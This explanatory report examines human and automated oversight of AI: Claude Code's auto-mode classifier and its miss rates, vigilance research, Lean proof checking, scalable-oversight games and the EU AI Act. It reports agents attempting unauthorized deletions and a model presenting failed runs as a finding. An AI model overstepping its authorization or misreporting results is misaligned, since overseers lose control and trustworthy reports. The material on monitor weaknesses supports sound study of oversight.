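Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting a task, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Many of these rejections must come from people who want a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, it shows that people read plans and are willing to reject them. In a small survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred an agent to check in at important milestones.

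Many users have also stopped seeing the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without a classifier, these users would often have no check on the agent's actions.

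### How the classifier decides

The classifier is part of Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Auto mode is the usual starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review and undo them with version control software. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and access to websites.

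The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding. This second review reduces the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent, but it raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent in Anthropic's test on real cases.

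More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, disabling logs and bypassing review. The classifier also checks whether the user authorized the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

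The classifier judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something, and an attacker's instructions on a web page don't reach it directly. This also leaves the classifier with less context. If an agent cancels job 123, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

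An agent whose action is blocked gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it shuts down.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier's results depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic then used the findings to improve the classifier. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues instead gave agents loosely worded maintenance tasks and recorded what the agents tried to do.

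| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed | Harmless or authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by agents at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Loosely worded maintenance tasks | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
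| Same actions, with the user's limits stated | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

The 17 percent miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for changes to high-stakes infrastructure.

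Consent was hard to judge in the maintenance tasks because the relevant rules were usually missing from the available information. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Across three companies' products, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger checking models did not reliably help because they also lacked this information.

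When the researchers added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, such as delete only the user's own files, misses and false alarms both fell sharply. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, no agent proposed an unauthorized action. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key and ordinary users would leave things out. But users usually know whose files they mean, and saying so before the task may help more than approving many separate actions during it.

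Weaker evidence from everyday use also favors the classifier. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What the person adds

An obvious proposal is to keep both checks. If the classifier catches a share *c* of dangerous commands, people catch a share *h*, and the two fail independently, then:

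combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − h)

With the results of Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate with the person added would be 1 − 0.11 × 0.864, or about 90.5 percent, which is only 1.5 percentage points higher than without the person.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because it assumes independence, meaning that people do as well on the commands the classifier misses as on the others. In the experiment they did worse, probably because some commands that the classifier misses also look harmless to people. The classifier missed 116 commands, and people stopped 6 of those, or 5 percent, whereas independence would predict about 16. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent.

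In real use, automation bias could widen the gap, since people would know that a classifier had already approved each command. The classifier would also have removed most of the dangerous commands, so people would see them about a ninth as often.

Suppose an agent issues 100,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and the classifier stops 89 of the dangerous ones. If people then read every command for five seconds, they spend 139 hours and stop about one more dangerous command.

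Developers would have less to read if the system showed them only the commands that the classifier blocked. With false alarms at 0.4 percent, that would be about 490 commands, nearly one in five of them dangerous. But people can release commands that the classifier correctly blocked. In one of Yan's conditions, a model sent all seven oversteps to the participants, who approved them 46 percent of the time. If developers released dangerous commands at that rate, only 48 of the 89 would stay blocked, and the system would be much less safe than with the classifier alone.

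Developers would probably be stricter, because some of Yan's oversteps were mild. Participants in this group approved making an unrequested call to the airport 84 percent of the time, but approved permanently deleting an old timesheet only 36 percent of the time. Even so, these wrong overrides are a good reason to send most blocked actions back to the agent, as Claude Code does, before asking a person to approve them.

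### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users have moved away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

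Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

The study did not measure how many harmful actions either group stopped. Users made about a third of interruptions to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17 percent because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The group that interrupted more could therefore have been paying closer attention or working on harder tasks.

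Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is much less useful against a command that deletes a database in a second. Such actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic's model rated only 0.8 percent as irreversible. If software can identify these actions reliably, it could request approval for them and let people supervise the rest by watching.

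### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In 1943, Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps, and had to respond whenever it made a double step. Their attention had declined after 30 minutes, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

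Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes the results. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. One possibility is that people become worse at telling targets from everything else. Another is that they start to demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

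d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer at first refuses 50 percent of dangerous commands and 2 percent of harmless ones, and an hour later refuses 16 percent and 0.1 percent. d′ is about 2.1 both times, so the reviewer can still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before but has become far more reluctant to refuse.

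Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop looking for part of the time. The right remedy depends on the explanation. A clearer description would help someone who can't tell which commands are dangerous, but not someone who has stopped reading. Anthropic's published results don't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they can't be used to tell which of these happened.

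Unlike a signal on Mackworth's clock, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for X-ray images, which experts can study for as long as they like. People still miss targets in such images when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent of trials.

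Even trained professionals miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later viewed the same 100 cases in a separate session, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

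People seem to miss rare targets partly because their minds wander when they seldom find anything. The title of a 60-person study by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gives this as the main reason: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

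### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond a single tiring session and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who hand their work to agents, and add that beginners may never acquire the judgment they need to check that work.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training could then produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

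Some of the proposed remedies fall to the companies that build agents. Their interfaces could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or present a finished group of related changes for review together. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between work with and without AI, and have them regularly practice without it. They could also plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training.

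Mackworth's results support giving reviewers breaks, and Anthropic's test shows a clear decline over a session. The evidence that people who supervise coding agents lose skill permanently is weaker, since it rests partly on self-reports and on early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. Planting errors is a good way to measure reviewers' catch rate, but it is less certain to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among real ones did not improve detection over having two people read each image. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance.

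They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine user judges a page already in front of them, whereas an agent's supervisor has to authorize actions while keeping track of a long plan. The reply is persuasive about the difficulty of the task, but people may also adapt by giving up step-by-step approval, as many experienced Claude Code users have.

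For routine commands, replacing the approval prompts is the better choice. Even if breaks and better interfaces tripled the testers' catch rate, it would be about 41 percent, less than half the classifier's. Breaks and better interfaces are more promising for rare decisions that allow time for thought, such as approving a plan, reviewing a finished set of changes or altering a system that customers depend on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it.

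Users may need help setting those limits, however. In another of Yan's conditions, participants wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions as each action came up. They approved two-thirds of the oversteps they saw and blocked only about 40 percent of all oversteps, a smaller share than participants who decided on every action individually. A limit tied to the task, such as "delete only my own files," may work better because the user doesn't have to foresee every future case.

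Auto mode still depends on a person when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent. By then, the user may not have looked at the session for an hour, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do and why it was blocked. Anthropic's experiment tested ordinary prompts in sessions that people were actively following. The company could test how well this human backup works by planting dangerous requests at the point where auto mode returns control to the user.

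## Checking AI work that the reviewer could not have done

Breaks and fewer prompts can help a programmer who is too tired to read an agent's requests properly, but not one who reads every line and still can't tell whether it is right. This competence limit applies whenever an AI system knows more about a task than the reviewer does, and more time may not remove it.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports, 10 of them seriously wrong, and the reviewer can't tell the good from the bad. If the reviewer becomes suspicious and rejects 20, they will on average stop 2 of the 10 bad reports and 18 good ones, the same as if they had rejected 20 at random. If they reject more, they will stop more bad reports but also more good ones, in the same proportion.

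### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an experienced player an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. The reviewer confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that nobody has changed the printed clues. A ten-year-old can check a champion's solution, because the rules are complete and everything they require is visible in the grid.

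A reviewer cannot fully check a business forecast when it is made. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new shop will sell $2 million of goods in its first year. The reviewer can check the addition, but the total depends on how many customers will come, which the reviewer cannot determine from the document. The company will find out whether the forecast was right a year later, after it has signed the lease.

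Even then, one result is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because luck also affects the outcome. A company would need about 140 forecasts to tell a forecaster who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent of the time. This assumes it accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Until the company has that record, its reviewer needs to know nearly as much about the market as the forecaster does.

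Most professional work falls between these examples. Software can pass every test and still have a flaw that no test covers. A reviewer needs only one example to show that a flaw exists, but may have to check every possible case to show that there are none.

### What a proof checker does

Mathematics is the most favorable case for human review of advanced AI work. Some AI results are almost as easy to check as a sudoku. The Jacobian conjecture held, roughly, that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes an AI-found counterexample short enough to fit in one social media post. The counterexample is a function of this kind that gives the same output for several different inputs, so it cannot be reversed. Other mathematicians could confirm this by doing the calculation.

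Long proofs are much harder to check. Fortune (2026) notes that experts may need months of explanation before they trust a proof of hundreds of pages, and that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. Unlike a human author, a model has no reputation to lose by doing this.

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, avoids this problem by having a computer check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The author then takes two even numbers, a + a and b + b, and gives a + b as the k for their sum. Lean checks that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) follows from the rules of addition. If the author left out this step because it seemed obvious, and Lean could not fill it in, Lean would reject the proof.

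In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check of a proof, using fixed rules of logic. The result does not depend on whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written separate checkers that can check the same proof. Scientific American describes certification in Lean as all but guaranteeing that a proof is correct.

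### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A result from November 2026 shows how much this can change a reviewer's job. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes like cubes but in any number of dimensions. It concerns the most edges that the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another can have, which is three for a cube.

In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch suggested that any two corners of a shape with n flat sides in d dimensions are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. For a cube, that limit is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needed about 5 percent more edges than the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n³ + d², could still be an upper limit.

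On November 24, OpenAI released an AI system's proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010. Nobody could check the new result by building a shape that violates the conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest such shape has so many dimensions that writing out the number would take about ten billion billion digits. Huiberts, who works in this area, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

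Lean's check is a reasonable basis for belief, provided that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant. If the definition of an edge had left some edges out, routes would have looked longer than they are, and Lean could have certified an answer to a different question. Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead a careless author. Its standard library makes 3 − 5 equal 0 for whole numbers that can't be negative. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because no such primes exist.

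Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, likewise argues that people still have to check what the formal statement means in another of OpenAI's proofs. They must read the theorem and every definition it depends on, and use Lean to list the unproved assumptions in the proof. This takes expertise, but far less work than reading the whole proof. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

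Many AI proofs have no Lean version. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the company's results as of October, lists 188 papers and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." To check those results, people have to either read the argument or wait for someone to translate it into Lean.

Lean also can't determine what a theorem means for anyone's work. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope, but Huiberts explains that the disproof has little practical relevance because real software uses tricks that the mathematical model leaves out. Someone who knew only that the proof was correct could have wrongly concluded that it was bad news for companies that use the method.

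### Research without an answer key

In open-ended research, no program can check each step, so the reviewer's own knowledge matters much more. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

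In October, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch published on November 17, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. Even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell short. Benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so a high score can hide weaknesses that an expert would notice.

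In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. When the same model had to design a graphic from examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information for the graphic to be clear.

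In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report would have seen a clear numerical result. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to open the run records and know that a large share of empty answers often means the limit was set badly.

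Epoch's staff could find such errors because they do these tasks themselves. The comparison therefore can't show how many errors a less expert reviewer would miss, or how well Epoch's own staff would grade a model better at the work than they are.

A known result can partly replace that expertise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise," but the graders could see how small the improvement was by comparing it with the published result. A company doing new research would have no such comparison and might mistake the same result for a breakthrough.

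Models do much better when researchers can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, such as deception, and scored the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. A model can learn to do well on one benchmark without behaving better, so Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and a separate audit of longer conversations. People chose these measures and had to make sure that a good score meant what they wanted it to mean, much as a mathematician has to check that a formal statement says what was intended.

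*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than experts can review, or narrow it by giving them better tools.

### Using AI to judge stronger AI

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise systems that may be better at the task than they are. Most methods depend on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A manager who would not notice that a sales forecast counts the same customers twice can confirm the error once somebody points to the line.

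In assisted critique, one AI system does the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person checks each flaw. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. It found more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer false problems than the model alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

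In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a less capable judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. People chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged COVID-19 claims about 10 percent more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after consulting only one.

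These results are encouraging, but most people could have understood the stories and the evidence about COVID-19 if they had read them. The judges lacked information, whereas someone reviewing an advanced physics paper may lack the training to follow a quotation from it. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that the judge loses track before the other side reaches the flaw. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that weaker models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

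*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how quickly success falls. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If a player's rating is g points below an opponent's, the usual formula for the weaker player's chance of winning (ignoring draws) is:

P(weaker player wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

A player who is 200 points behind wins about 24 percent of the time. At 400 points the figure is 9 percent, and at 800 it is 1 percent.

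Oversight does not have to follow this formula exactly, because a model with much greater general ability may be only slightly better at deceiving a judge. The researchers therefore had AI models of different strengths play four games that resemble oversight, and measured how much general ability helped in each. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was:

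| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further when the system at the end of the chain was stronger. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more places for the chain to fail. If each of five steps works 90 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the chain works only 59 percent of the time. The percentages in the table were calculated from games between AI models, so they don't predict how often a person would miss a flawed research report. They suggest that a method that works in debate may fail at finding hidden code, and that developers need to test each use separately.

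An AI judge also has to be impartial. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it. RAND, an American research organization, notes that existing AI judges often disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields, but that grading by experts is slow and expensive. Using a different company's model as the judge would help with self-preference, but less with mistakes that both models make because they learned from similar data, just as a second missile sensor adds little if the same fault sets off both.

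People can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as increasingly unreliable for oversight.

Scalable oversight methods are still mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also found no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. A debate can help a person judge one disputed claim, but someone first has to decide which of the thousands of claims to dispute.

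## Laws that require a human overseer

Legislators have often required a person to oversee AI that affects people's jobs, benefits or liberty. Their laws describe what the overseer should be able to do, but seldom require evidence that anyone can do it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and the courts, as well as AI with a safety function in products such as lifts.

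The law divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

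Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI system that transcribes and evaluates what job applicants say. The transcription is less accurate for some applicants, so the evaluation may treat them unfairly. Under Article 14, the provider must enable the recruiter overseeing such a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. The recruiter must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system safely. In Gaube and colleagues' plan, a recruiter who suspects a bad transcript ignores the evaluation and assesses the applicant independently. The recruiter's colleagues who monitor results across many applicants can switch the evaluation off.

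Article 14 also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. A provider might satisfy this wording with an on-screen warning, even if it changes no one's behavior.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct a misread résumé or adjust a ranking. These questions are useful, but an employer could answer yes to both and still have recruiters who miss most errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or review time and, unlike the US reactor guide NUREG-1852, does not require a timed trial with ordinary staff.

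The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks are important because two-person crews in the automation bias experiments did no better than individuals. But two people who work apart can still be misled by the same resemblance. The rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can have especially serious consequences in their work.

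These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now take effect on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same version afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. The amendments also softened a general duty to train staff, so that employers must support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

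*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will settle whether a system's human fallback is real. This is slightly too strong, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts some automated decisions.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful."

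The GDPR belongs to the first group. With some exceptions, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly contrasts the GDPR's test of whether a person took part in the decision with the requirement for effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. A person on the loop who can really intervene may therefore protect people better than one in the loop who rubber-stamps each case.

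People often use discretion badly. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

Policies that ask for meaningful involvement generally call for overseers who can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green found little evidence that these conditions solve the problem. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, which is a reason to doubt that Article 14's "remain aware" provision will achieve much.

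Some of the evidence was positive. When a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software that sometimes displayed wrong risk scores, staff overrode many of the errors. They had the caller's account of the family's situation, which gave them evidence independent of the score.

Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes weak software look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court should have examined whether it was good enough.

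Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify that use in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not proceed without democratic approval. If officials do not trust the software to work without frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

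This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on an overseer. It would also take time, and meanwhile the agency would continue with its existing staff, who also make mistakes. Whether waiting is safer depends on how well people perform with AI compared with how they perform alone.

### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did separately and together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the arrangement many oversight laws are written for.

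The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score together − average score alone) / standard deviation

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* covers experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them new. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of the results come from experiments that also measured how AI performed alone.

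| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Same comparison, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | – |
| Same comparison, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | – |

AI helped people on average, but a person and an AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the pair's average at about the 41st percentile of the better one's solo scores. The two estimates of this loss are too close to show that it is growing.

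One set of experiments shows why the relative ability of people and AI matters. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

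This is a problem for laws that require a person to have the final say. Agencies often buy software because it outperforms their staff, and in those cases giving staff the final say tended to make decisions less accurate than the AI's alone. But where AI outperformed people, people working with AI still did much better than people alone (g = +0.74). *Humanwashing* therefore goes too far in concluding that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. A better model may improve the results of people working with AI, even if they fall further behind the AI alone.

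Results in the 2024 analysis also depended on the type of task. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose between fixed options (−0.27) but seemed to gain when they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero). In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because the experiments also differed in other ways. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers, with little human checking.

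The analyses also partly revise Green's view of explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output, though this does not show that they became better at catching its errors.

Average accuracy is an incomplete test of oversight because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong, five of which leave a family without income. A caseworker corrects those five but introduces 20 small payment errors. Total errors rise from 50 to 65, yet most people would prefer the caseworker's results. An agency defending human review on this ground needs to show that its staff catch the serious errors.

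### Can police save time and still check the work?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that some uses of AI make meaningful review self-defeating. It distinguishes narrow AI, built for one task, from general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. A narrow system might produce a risk score with a known error rate, and an officer can add context the system lacks. A general-purpose model can do the officer's own analytical work by summarizing a whole case file.

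To find a mistake in the summary, the officer has to know what a correct one would contain. Unless the officer already knows this, and so didn't need the summary, they must go through the file, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police can have the promised time savings or meaningful review, but not both. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific policing tasks.

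The argument assumes that checking takes as long as doing, but the time needed to check depends on the kind of error. Suppose an officer needs 60 minutes to read a file and 30 to summarize it. If an AI system writes the summary and links every statement to its source, the officer can check the links in 10 minutes. That would catch an invented statement, but not a threat that the summary left out. To find omissions, the officer must also read the file, which raises the total to 70 minutes and reduces the time saved from 80 minutes to 20.

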